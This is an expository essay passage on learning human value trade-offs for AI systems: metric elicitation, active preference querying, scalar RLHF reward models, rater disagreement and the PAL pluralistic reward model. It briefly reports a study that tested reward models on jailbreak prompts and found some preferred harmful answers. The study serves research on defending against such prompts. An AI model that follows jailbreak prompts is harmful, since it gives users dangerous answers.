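At ten seconds per question, 265 questions take about 45 minutes and 19,000 take 53 hours. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows with the number of unknowns almost as slowly as is possible for any method, but the number could still be larger than necessary by a large constant factor. With two rates, there are four unknown ratios, and estimating all four to about one part in 100 takes roughly 27 bits of information. A yes/no answer provides at most one bit, so 265 questions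 is about ten times the minimum.

Researchers can ask fewer questions if they assume that B has no interactions or that similar categories share weights. Hiranandani and colleagues also suggest letting a website's users act as the rater, by giving two groups different classifiers and seeing which group is more engaged. That would supply plenty of answers, but they would reflect what holds people's attention, which may not be what they value.

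The simulated raters all answered according to a quadratic measure, as the method assumes. In one test, the researchers ranked classifiers trained on real data for two groups, men and women. On a census dataset, the estimated measure ranked the classifiers almost exactly as the rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 means the same order). A standard measure that weighs all errors and all gaps equally had a correlation of only 0.38. Choosing a default measure can therefore be a substantial value judgement, at least if real preferences vary as much as the random ones in the simulation.

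### Ten people and a cancer test

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tried the linear search on people, which they believe nobody had done before. Ten participants compared breast cancer classifiers, whose results per 100 patients were shown in flow charts and bar charts. All were aged 25 to 28 and university-educated. Five had no knowledge of healthcare, two had some, and three didn't say.

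All participants thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but their estimated ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31. Six participants had ratios of 6 or 7. The highest ratios are also the least certain, because the search stops once the range of possible thresholds narrows to a fixed width. For the two participants at 31, that final range corresponds to ratios from about 20 to 63, whereas for those at 7 it corresponds to ratios from 6 to 8.

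After the search, each participant compared 15 random pairs of classifiers. The estimated measure matched 73% to 100% of each participant's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten participants. Ali and colleagues point out that these figures are hard to judge without a baseline. Random pairs may include many easy ones, and a crude rule, such as always choosing the classifier that missed fewer cancers, might also have done well.

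The interviews are better evidence for the method's premise. None of the participants could say with full confidence how much worse a missed cancer was, and they agreed that comparing classifiers was easier. But they also wanted to know the share of cancers each classifier caught and how each kind of error would affect patients. Their answers may therefore depend partly on how the researchers present the results.

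### What choosing questions requires

A well-chosen comparison can distinguish between explanations that fit all the existing data, as in the earlier example of d and the response at (0, 0). Metric elicitation is designed to include the kind of close call that was missing from the admissions records, and it can vary one rate while keeping the others almost constant. Passively collected data may never include such a comparison, however many choices they contain.

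This is possible because researchers can produce classifiers with the rates they want by moving a threshold slightly or mixing two classifiers. A university can't create an applicant with particular grades and test scores. AI responses fall in between, since a developer can generate as many as it likes but can't easily make one slightly more cautious without changing anything else. With classifiers, the rater also has to judge a whole system from a few summary rates, which don't show what happened to individual patients.

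### Active questions for language models

The strongest recent result for language models is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). With fewer than 20,000 choices, their system matched the performance of standard RLHF with 200,000. It estimates the uncertainty in each response's reward and uses this to select which two responses to compare. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts.

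Choosing the questions accounts for only part of this gain. The frequent updates also help, as does a small adjustment to the training signal that prevents performance from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues simulated the choices with a larger reward model trained on human feedback, rather than collecting them from people. They also extrapolate that a million choices would match a billion under the standard method.

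Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from selecting pairs instead of drawing them at random. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. Selection made each training cycle about 20 times slower. Its clearest benefit was preventing occasional collapses in one small model.

These results come from a single selection rule, tested with AI judges on models of up to seven billion parameters. The rule picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, but then the pair of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. Metric elicitation does nearly the opposite by asking about close calls, so the experiment doesn't rule out that close calls work better than random pairs.

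Neither project estimates how raters weigh particular values. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) comes closer by describing a person's preferences as weights on a set of base rewards. It estimates the weights by repeatedly asking about the pair of responses for which the person's preference is most uncertain. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also choose which objective to ask about, such as helpfulness or honesty, and report better results than earlier active methods with the same number of labels.

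In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much uncertainty about such weights remains after a few comparisons. In simulations that followed their model, intervals meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so about 89% of the time, with either 10 or 25 comparisons. A researcher could use intervals like these to decide when to stop asking.

The best questions also depend on what the researcher wants to learn. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes asking about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the language model. This avoids collecting answers about responses the model would never give. But if every good response is already cautious, such questions may reveal little about how much helpfulness people would give up for caution.

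## The scalar reward model of reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, the standard method for training language models on human choices, engineers fit a scalar reward model and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Metric elicitation uses questions to find weights, but RLHF leaves any weighting of helpfulness against caution implicit in the score, where it is hard to find afterwards.

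### From choices to a trained model

The data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a rater's choice between them. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that raters often also record how much better one response is. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale. But nearly every developer reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards how strong each preference was.

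In this literature x usually stands for the prompt and y for the response, so r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra part that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a number. For each comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

where y₊ is the chosen response, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small.

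Engineers then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for changing too much. For each prompt, the objective is the average reward minus γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from the original ones. The objective is highest when each response's probability equals its original probability times exp(r(x, y)/γ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

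The four responses from the first example have scores of −4 for a, −8 for b, −4.6 for c and −1.4 for d. Suppose the original model gives each with equal probability. With γ = 4, the trained model gives d 46% of the time and b 9% of the time. With γ = 1, it gives d 90% of the time and b almost never. The sizes of the score differences therefore matter as well as the order of the scores, unless the penalty is so weak that the model always gives the highest-scoring response.

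### What the choices determine

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if p is the probability that a rater chooses y over y′, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Unlimited choices between two responses would determine the choice probability p, and therefore the difference between their rewards. These differences add up, so the data also determine the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt that are linked by a chain of comparisons. The data can't determine a constant added to every reward for a prompt, since adding ten points to all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged.

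This ambiguity does no harm when training the language model, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats such cases generally, by comparing what a data source leaves undetermined about the reward with what the intended use requires. Some uses require the constant. For example, a developer might look for the prompts with the lowest average reward to find the model's weakest subjects, but the human choices don't determine how rewards compare across prompts.

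The scale of the reward depends on the assumption that every choice is equally noisy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the amount of randomness vary between responses. Doubling every reward and every standard deviation then leaves the choices unchanged. To fix this, the paper proposes adding two "anchors" per response, which are the probabilities that its utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The anchors determine both the reward and the randomness, but they require data that comparisons don't supply.

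### A metric is also a reward

Write z for a response's feature vector, since x and y are now taken. For one rater with ideal point u, the score based on squared distance is

r(z) = −(z − u)ᵀM(z − u).

This is an ordinary scalar reward. M is minus half its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), and the ideal point is where its first derivatives are zero. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither M nor the ideal point.

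The quadratic form also determines the missing constant, because the reward must be zero at the ideal point. If the quadratic form is right, we can work out how far the best available response falls short of what the rater wants, even though the data contain only comparisons between responses. An ordinary reward model can't do this, because the extra information comes entirely from the assumption that the reward is quadratic.

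That assumption fails for a rater for whom more is always better. As the admissions section showed, the reward then approaches a weighted sum, wᵀz, as the ideal point recedes and M shrinks. The sum's second derivatives are zero, so we could not recover M even if we knew the reward exactly. But w gives the trade-offs, so a reward model for this rater still has everything training needs.

Curvature also depends on the coordinates. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model can be viewed as an embedding, which turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, followed by a weighted sum of that list. The reward is linear in the embedding, so its Hessian with respect to the embedding is zero. This holds even for a rater with an ideal point, because the embedding can include squares and products. In two dimensions, for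 example, the squared-distance reward is a weighted sum of z₁, z₂, z₁², z₂² and z₁z₂, plus a constant. M is therefore defined only after someone has chosen the dimensions, such as helpfulness and caution, and their units.

A value metric and a reward model both produce a single number. For the metric, the researcher assumes that the score falls quadratically with distance from a point, but for the reward model, the researcher lets a neural network determine the score's shape.

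With several raters, there is also the matter of which parts they share. If they all have the same M but different ideal points uₖ, their average reward is

−(z − ū)ᵀM(z − ū) − constant,

where ū is the average ideal point and the constant depends on how spread out the ideal points are. One score can therefore describe the average of the whole group. But suppose half the raters want two units more caution than the average and half want two units less. The average reward is highest at the middle level, which is two units from everyone's ideal. It would have its peak in the same place if every rater wanted the middle level. A model that keeps the ideal points separate can tell these groups apart, and an assistant that used it could give each rater the answer they want.

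### Reading a metric from a trained reward model

If M is in the second derivatives, it might seem possible to extract it from a reward model that a company has already trained. We can't differentiate a score with respect to caution when the input is text. But an editor could write four versions of a response, one with more detail, one with more caveats, one with both and one with neither. For steps of one unit, the quadratic form implies

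r(both) − r(detail) − r(caution) + r(neither) = −2m₁₂.

The prompt's constant cancels in this expression. With the matrix from the first example and the ideal as the starting point, the expression gives −4.6 + 1 + 2 − 0 = −1.6, so m₁₂ = 0.8, as it should.

However, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the reward. If the scores were minus the unsquared distance, they would rank all responses in the same order, but the same calculation would give −2.14 + 1 + 1.41 − 0 = 0.27. The sign has flipped, so someone who assumed the quadratic form would conclude that detail and caution are complements rather than substitutes. Choice rates can distinguish the two shapes in principle, but only if people's inconsistency follows the logistic curve. A reward model that picks the preferred response every time could still have the wrong curvature.

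Adding and subtracting four scores also magnifies their errors. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the combination has a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with 1.6. Averaging over many prompts would reduce this error, but it wouldn't correct for a consistent side effect of the edits. For example, if the edits made the cautious versions longer, the estimate would mix a dislike of length with a dislike of caution.

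Repeating the calculation from other starting points would test whether M is the same everywhere, as it is for a quadratic reward. If M varied, it would describe the reward only locally, and there would be no single metric to extract. Even a constant curvature might not match that of any individual rater, because the reward was learned from many people's choices.

### When raters disagree

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response B to response A by two points of utility, and the other 40% prefer A to B by four. On average, A is better by 0.4 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group chooses A 12% of the time and the smaller group 98%, so A wins only 46% of the votes. The fitted reward for A is therefore 0.14 lower than B's.

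| A's lead for 60% of raters | A's lead for 40% of raters | Average lead | Share choosing A | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 0.4 | 46.4% | −0.14 |
| −2 | 40 | 14.8 | 47.2% | −0.11 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 51.0% | 0.04 |

The second row shows that the minority can't make A win by preferring it more strongly. People who already choose A 98% of the time can add at most two percentage points, so A still loses even if their utility increases tenfold. The votes for two language models in the earlier example of repeated comparisons gave the wrong result for the same reason.

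In the third row, all the differences are ten times smaller and the fit ranks the responses correctly. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so averaging the choices there is almost the same as averaging the utilities. Close comparisons therefore reduce the distortion and narrow down M. But they require many votes, about 11,000 for a share of 51% to be two standard errors above one half.

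*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the standard fit gives less influence to raters whose choices are more predictable. The proof assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of features and that the feature differences between the compared responses are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' own weight vectors. Each rater counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), the variance of their choice when they pick the first response with probability p. This average is 0.25 for a rater who always chooses at random and 0.0196 for one who chooses their preferred response with 98% probability in every comparison, so the second rater counts about a thirteenth as much.

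Whether this is a mistake depends on what the reward should represent. Aouad and colleagues want it to represent average utility, and cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both have consistent preferences over gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities are for fixed outcomes rather than the gambles the theorem covers.

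Comparing utilities between people is also a problem because, as the admissions section explained, choices can't separate how much a rater cares from how consistently they answer. The 40% in the example may have a great deal at stake, or they may be careful readers with a mild preference. Adding up utilities from the Bradley–Terry model would give careful readers more weight, which is not what Harsanyi intended.

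### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

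They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Reading about it slightly inconveniences these users, but it can matter enormously to the others. The information therefore has a high average utility but a low Borda count, so RLHF would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

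The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the raters compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70% because everyone prefers B to C. B therefore gets the higher reward. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so a developer could cause this reversal just by sampling more weak responses like C.

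Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average utility when disagreement has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. This assumption is plausible for careless mistakes but less so for differences in values, since people are likely to disagree more about an answer on abortion than about a recipe. They also prove that comparisons alone can't always recover this ranking, a limit noted earlier for one vote per person. Regression on numerical ratings would recover it if raters could report their utilities, so one disadvantage of comparisons is that they discard the strength of each preference.

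Disagreement can also arise when one dataset combines two sets of instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the response pairs on helpfulness and honesty, and the other half on harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which instructions the raters followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

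| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a probability for each of several possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues rank responses by a very low percentile of this distribution, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Using the low percentile accounts for the improvement, because ranking by the average of the same distribution gave a rate of 32.1%, which is worse than the standard model's.

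The combined model has an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness that no rater chose. Suppose a response would beat 90% of the alternatives on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness. With equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, its Borda count is 0.55. If 70% of the comparisons concerned harmlessness, it would be 0.41. The exchange rate depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collects. In a value metric with a separate entry for each value, those numbers would affect how precisely we know the weights, but they shouldn't change the weights themselves.

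### Losing a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets a higher count. Ge and colleagues show that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward must be a weighted sum of given features.

Voting theory provides two requirements for testing the fit. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank one response above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some weighted sum ranks every pair the way the majority does, the fit produces that ranking. The Bradley–Terry loss can violate both requirements, even when every rater ranks every response. So can a broad class of convex losses, including the hinge loss that Xu and Davenport used for the admissions data.

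In a version of their counterexample, 60% of raters weight two features (1, 4) and 40% weight them (−1, 0). Response c is at (0, 0) and response c′ is at (−ε, ε/2), where ε is tiny, so both groups rate c′ higher by ε. The other four responses are at (2, 1), at (1, 1), and at a near-copy of each that is lower by ε on the first feature. The 60% rank the well-separated responses in one order and the 40% in the reverse order, and a model can fit this pattern using the first feature alone. As ε approaches zero, the fitted weights approach about (0.27, 0), so the model scores c′ below c.

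The unanimous comparison is only one of 15 pairs, and because c and c′ are nearly identical, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. This is a problem for learning values from small, carefully controlled edits, because a few large, contentious differences in the data can outweigh them. A single metric fitted to everyone's pooled choices is also linear in its unknowns, so using a quadratic form instead of a neural network doesn't obviously prevent this.

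Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It considers the responses that some weighted sum can put first without violating a unanimous preference, and ranks first the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills the remaining places in the same way. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform RLHF in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) builds on this with an algorithm for learning linear rewards. The algorithm violates the two requirements less often than the Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real preferences.

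### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues change only the loss. Their sign estimator selects the reward that correctly predicts the most choices, regardless of how confident each prediction is. In effect, the aim is to match the majority's choice on every pair.

This works if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every rater who values something more than average, another values it less by the same amount. The response with the higher average utility is then also the one most raters prefer. The 60/40 example breaks this condition, because 60% of raters are 2.4 below the average and 40% are 3.6 above it. The sign estimator would rank B higher because 54% choose it, as the standard method does.

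To test the method, the researchers used a language model to simulate 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. For each of 43,834 pairs of responses, the model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate a vector of 2,880 weights for each person. They treated the average of these vectors as the truth and tried to recover it from simulated choices.

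| Spread of the simulated preferences | Error in direction, standard | Error in direction, sign | Pairs ranked wrongly, standard | Pairs ranked wrongly, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 12 times as large | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method seems to work despite some violations. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that sorts raters into two, three or five groups and fits a reward to each. But these results come from a simulation that assumes each person's true utility is exactly a weighted sum of one language model's internal features.

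The more troubling result for a value metric is that an estimate can rank 88% of pairs correctly even when its weights are 63° from the true weights, where 90° would mean no relation. Similarly, Hiranandani and colleagues estimated a measure that had the wrong weights but ordered classifiers almost perfectly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out choices. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model's weights are right.

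The change of loss also has drawbacks. Minimizing the number of wrong predictions is not a convex problem, so the researchers approximate the count with a smooth function. Their bound on the error in direction shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

### Cycles

Groups of raters can also disagree in ways that no single score can fit. Suppose a third of them rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, the reward would have to drop by log 2, or about 0.69, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. These three differences would sum to 2.08, but differences around a loop must sum to zero. The best-fitting scalar reward gives all three responses the same score.

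A model that gives each rater a separate ideal point can represent this cycle. If the responses are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, a rater whose ideal point is near A and slightly towards B ranks them A, B, C, and the other two rankings arise in the same way. All the raters can use plain Euclidean distance, so the cycle comes entirely from averaging over raters with different ideal points.

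*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how such cycles interact with the embedding. It splits a reward model's excess loss (how much its loss exceeds that of a model that predicts every pooled choice rate exactly) into two parts. The embedding loss arises because the embedding treats some different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises because no score fits the choice rates that remain after those responses are merged. A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, since it separates responses that form cycles. In tests on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

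A finer embedding can't raise the lowest achievable total loss, because a reward model that uses it can still give the same scores as one with a coarser embedding. In the three-response cycle, merging two of the responses moves some of the loss from one part to the other and leaves the total unchanged. Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer embedding can make the fit worse, but a minimum at an intermediate size must come from something other than the added detail, such as limited data, imperfect training or the restrictions they place on the rewards.

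The split is still useful for thinking about value metrics. A metric on three named values is a very coarse embedding, because it treats any two responses with the same three numbers as identical. It may produce few cycles only because it maps the responses people disagree about to the same point.

### Attributes that vary together

Even a single, perfectly consistent rater's choices can fail to determine what the rater values. Suppose that each response the rater compares has the same surplus, e, of detail and of caution. Its squared distance from an ideal at zero is then (m₁₁ + m₂₂ + 2m₁₂)e². The choices can determine only the sum in brackets, which is 4.6 in the first example. A reward model would fit the data equally well whether the rater cares about both dimensions or only one. The difference appears only when the model scores a detailed response without caveats.

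*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer in such a case. It paired 11 "deep" values, such as justice and not causing harm, with 20 "shallow" preferences, such as formal or informal language. In the examples given to a model, a user always preferred the same combination of value and style, for instance not causing harm in formal language over justice in informal language. The test question then swapped the styles, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style.

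Across nine models and 104,725 trials, the models predicted that the user would follow the value only 30% of the time, with rates for individual models from 23% to 40%. Reading 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, and larger models generally did slightly worse. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate also varied by value, with 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

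The examples support both predictions equally, so the test measures which explanation a model defaults to, and a low rate isn't strictly an error. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting by value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rates. It would help to know what people predict in the same situation. In the closest check, participants chose the option that matched the value in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred.

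The models also learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about reward models, which learn from far larger datasets. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Developers can apply the same test design to a trained reward model by separating attributes that usually occur together and checking which one predicts the score.

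A metric with named dimensions makes the confounding easier to notice, though it does not remove it. A researcher can calculate the correlation between caution and formality in the data and see that their separate weights cannot be estimated. This works only if formality is one of the named dimensions. If the researcher records only the deep values, their weights will reflect choices that raters may have made based on style, as happened with the missing criteria in the admissions data. The remedy for either kind of model is to collect comparisons in which the attributes vary independently.

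### The case for a single score

A language model that has to give one answer must rank its options, or at least act as though it had. Raters may care about many things and disagree about all of them, but the model's reply still reflects some weighting of those things. A value metric also involves such a weighting, because it must turn a response into a distance before anyone can use it for training.

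A single score also makes training simple. The objective has a known solution for each prompt, and standard algorithms can approximate it. With several scores and no weights for combining them, many models would count as optimal, each better than the others in some respect, and someone would have to choose among them.

Scalar rewards also have a theoretical justification. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, a single utility function represents them. Lambert regards this theorem as the usual justification for fitting a scalar reward, but thinks essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and can be intransitive when the options are complicated. These objections also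 apply to a rater's metric, because the metric gives each response a fixed distance from a fixed ideal point. Rejecting scalars on these grounds would therefore mean rejecting most of the methods described so far.

The more practical advantage is that nobody needs to list the relevant values in advance. A reward model can learn that a tenfold error in a child's dose ruins an otherwise excellent answer, even if no one included dosage as a dimension. It can also learn preferences with thresholds or several peaks, which a quadratic form would smooth over. A flexible score is hard to improve on when data are plentiful and the aim is only to predict choices like those in the data.

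A standard reward model is hard to adjust in just one respect. If a hospital needs an assistant that is more cautious than the average rater would like, engineers would have to collect new comparisons, or add a separate score for caution and decide how much it should count. If they had a value metric instead, they could move the ideal point along the caution dimension and recalculate every score.

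## A reward model built on distances: PAL

Engineers can make an assistant more cautious by moving an ideal point only if the reward model has one. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for "pluralistic alignment", presents such a model for language and image generators. It combines the ideal points and shared metric of *One for All* with the neural networks of ordinary reward modelling.

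Nobody scores the responses for helpfulness or caution. PAL starts from the embedding that a pretrained "foundation" model computes from a text or image. Chen and colleagues doubt that plain distance between embeddings reflects what people find similar, so they train a map f from the embeddings into a new "latent" space where, ideally, it does. If z is a response's embedding, u is a rater's ideal point and the map is linear, f(z) = Az, the squared distance in the latent space is

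‖Az − Au‖² = (z − u)ᵀAᵀA(z − u).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance with M = AᵀA, so learning a linear f is the same as learning M. In practice f is a two-layer neural network, which can bend the space as well as stretch it, so no single matrix describes the distance.

### A fixed point or one that depends on the prompt

PAL has two variants. In PAL-A, each rater has one ideal point for all prompts, f takes the prompt and response together, and the score is −‖f(z) − f(u)‖².

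In PAL-B, the ideal depends on the prompt, since someone who wants a short answer about the weather may want a long one about a diagnosis. A function g turns the prompt c into a vector g(c), f places every response at distance 1 from the origin, and the score is the inner product ⟨f(z), g(c)⟩. This still ranks responses by distance, because

‖f(z) − g(c)‖² = 1 + ‖g(c)‖² − 2⟨f(z), g(c)⟩,

and only the last term varies between responses to the same prompt.

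Both variants build each rater's ideal from K prototypes that all raters share. Each rater has weights w₁, …, w_K that are at least zero and sum to one. In PAL-A the prototypes are points p₁, …, p_K, and the rater's ideal point is w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K. In PAL-B the prototypes are functions g₁, …, g_K, and the rater's function is w₁g₁ + … + w_Kg_K.

PAL-A and PAL-B can treat a moderate rater very differently. A PAL-B score is a weighted average of K ordinary rewards, ⟨f(z), g₁(c)⟩ to ⟨f(z), g_K(c)⟩. If one prototype gives cautious answers higher scores and the other points in exactly the opposite direction, a rater with half the weight on each scores every answer zero and is therefore indifferent to caution. In PAL-A with a linear map, the same weights put the rater's ideal halfway between the prototypes, so the rater prefers a medium level of caution. PAL-A's treatment of moderate raters seems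 more natural for caution.

### Placing a new rater

PAL fits f and the prototypes to all raters' answers, and each rater's weights to that rater's own answers. For a new rater, it keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights.

Suppose two prototypes lie at (0, 0) and (4, 2) in a latent space whose coordinates happen to be detail and caution. A rater with weight w on the second prototype has an ideal point at (4w, 2w). The table shows three of this rater's answers.

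| Options | First squared distance minus second | Choice | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (3, 2) | 24w − 12 | (3, 2) | w is above 0.5 |
| (2, 1) or (4, 2) | 20w − 15 | (2, 1) | w is below 0.75 |
| (2, 0) or (3, 2) | 16w − 9 | (3, 2) | w is above 0.56 |

After three answers, w lies between 0.56 and 0.75, so the ideal point is between (2.25, 1.125) and (3, 1.5). But real raters make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with w = 0.65 would give all three of these answers only 69% of the time, so a few more answers are advisable.

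The method is this quick because it assumes the ideal point lies on the line segment between the prototypes. A rater whose ideal is (1, 3), with little detail and a lot of caution, would give the same three answers. The model would then predict that this rater prefers (3, 1) to (1, 2), although (3, 1) is at squared distance 8 from the true ideal and (1, 2) is at squared distance 1. More questions can't fix this, because no value of w gives (1, 3).

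Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to people outside the prototypes' convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the prototypes. They suggest adding prototypes over time but leave this to future work. Until then, PAL is most likely to misplace people whose views were rare or absent among the original raters.

### What the theorems guarantee

With exact answers in ten dimensions, 100 raters with unrestricted ideal points needed to give about 10.6 answers each. If all the ideal points lie on one line, as with two prototypes, the same count gives about 1.7 answers each. The impossibility theorem for raters who give at most d answers doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each ideal point can be anywhere. But in 4,096 dimensions each rater would still have to give almost 84,000 answers, because prototypes simplify only the ideal points and M is as large as before.

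Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for yes/no answers when f is linear and the options are random points on a sphere. Let d be the number of dimensions and N the number of raters, who give m answers each. For new pairs judged by the same raters, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order

√((d² + Kd + KN) / (Nm)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Once N is on the order of d², this becomes √(K/m), compared with √(d/m) for the same argument without prototypes. The answers needed per rater therefore grow with the number of prototypes instead of the number of dimensions.

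A second theorem covers a new rater who also gives m answers. The corresponding bound is

√((d² + dK²) / N) + √(K/m).

The first term comes from errors in the shared metric and prototypes, and it doesn't shrink as the new rater answers more questions. The second term is the error in placing the new rater.

Both theorems concern prediction accuracy, so they don't guarantee that the estimated M is close to the true one. They also require far more raters than the main experiment had. One embedding that Chen and colleagues use has 768 numbers, so d² is about 590,000, but their experiment on summaries trains on ten raters.

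### Summaries

That experiment uses pairs of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. The ten raters each supplied at least 1,000 comparisons, and the training set contained 20,969 of them. Chen and colleagues then gave the model a few answers from each of 31 new raters and tested it on their remaining answers.

The baselines are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and P-DPO, a personalised version by Xinyu Li and colleagues. The small versions of PAL train only a two-layer network on top of a frozen language model, while the large versions also train the language model. All the PAL versions have two prototypes.

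| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, known raters | Accuracy, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.7 billion | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 6.7 billion | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A, small | 1.6 million | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-A, large | 352 million | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, small | 2.4 million | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-B, large | 352 million | 92.8% | 91.6% |

With ten answers from each new rater, the large PAL-B predicts their choices almost as well as those of the raters it was trained on. With a hundred answers, its accuracy rises only to 92.0%. At ten answers, it leads P-DPO by 37 percentage points, but this is less impressive given that P-DPO sees none of the new raters' answers and uses the same general profile for all of them.

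PAL-A is closer to a value metric than PAL-B, but it does worse with new raters. Even with 100 answers from each new rater, its large version reaches only 74.4% accuracy. The small version is barely better than guessing. Part of the problem is the embedding, since using a different language model raises the small version's accuracy on known raters to 73.0%. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and note that PAL-A may take more engineering effort.

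The disagreement in this experiment is also artificial. Li and colleagues had divided the ten raters into a majority who always prefer the longer summary and a minority who always prefer the shorter one. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the new raters to the majority group and relabelled the new raters' answers in the same way. A program that counted words and asked each new rater one question could therefore get nearly every answer right. The result shows that PAL can find two groups without being given a description of them, but not that it can learn how people's values really differ.

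An earlier version of *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) tested PAL-A on a different version of the summary data. PAL-A was 59.3% accurate with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, while Li and colleagues' method reached 61.7%. Extra prototypes made almost no difference, as we would expect if the raters mostly agreed or if PAL-A couldn't detect their differences.

### Images and personas

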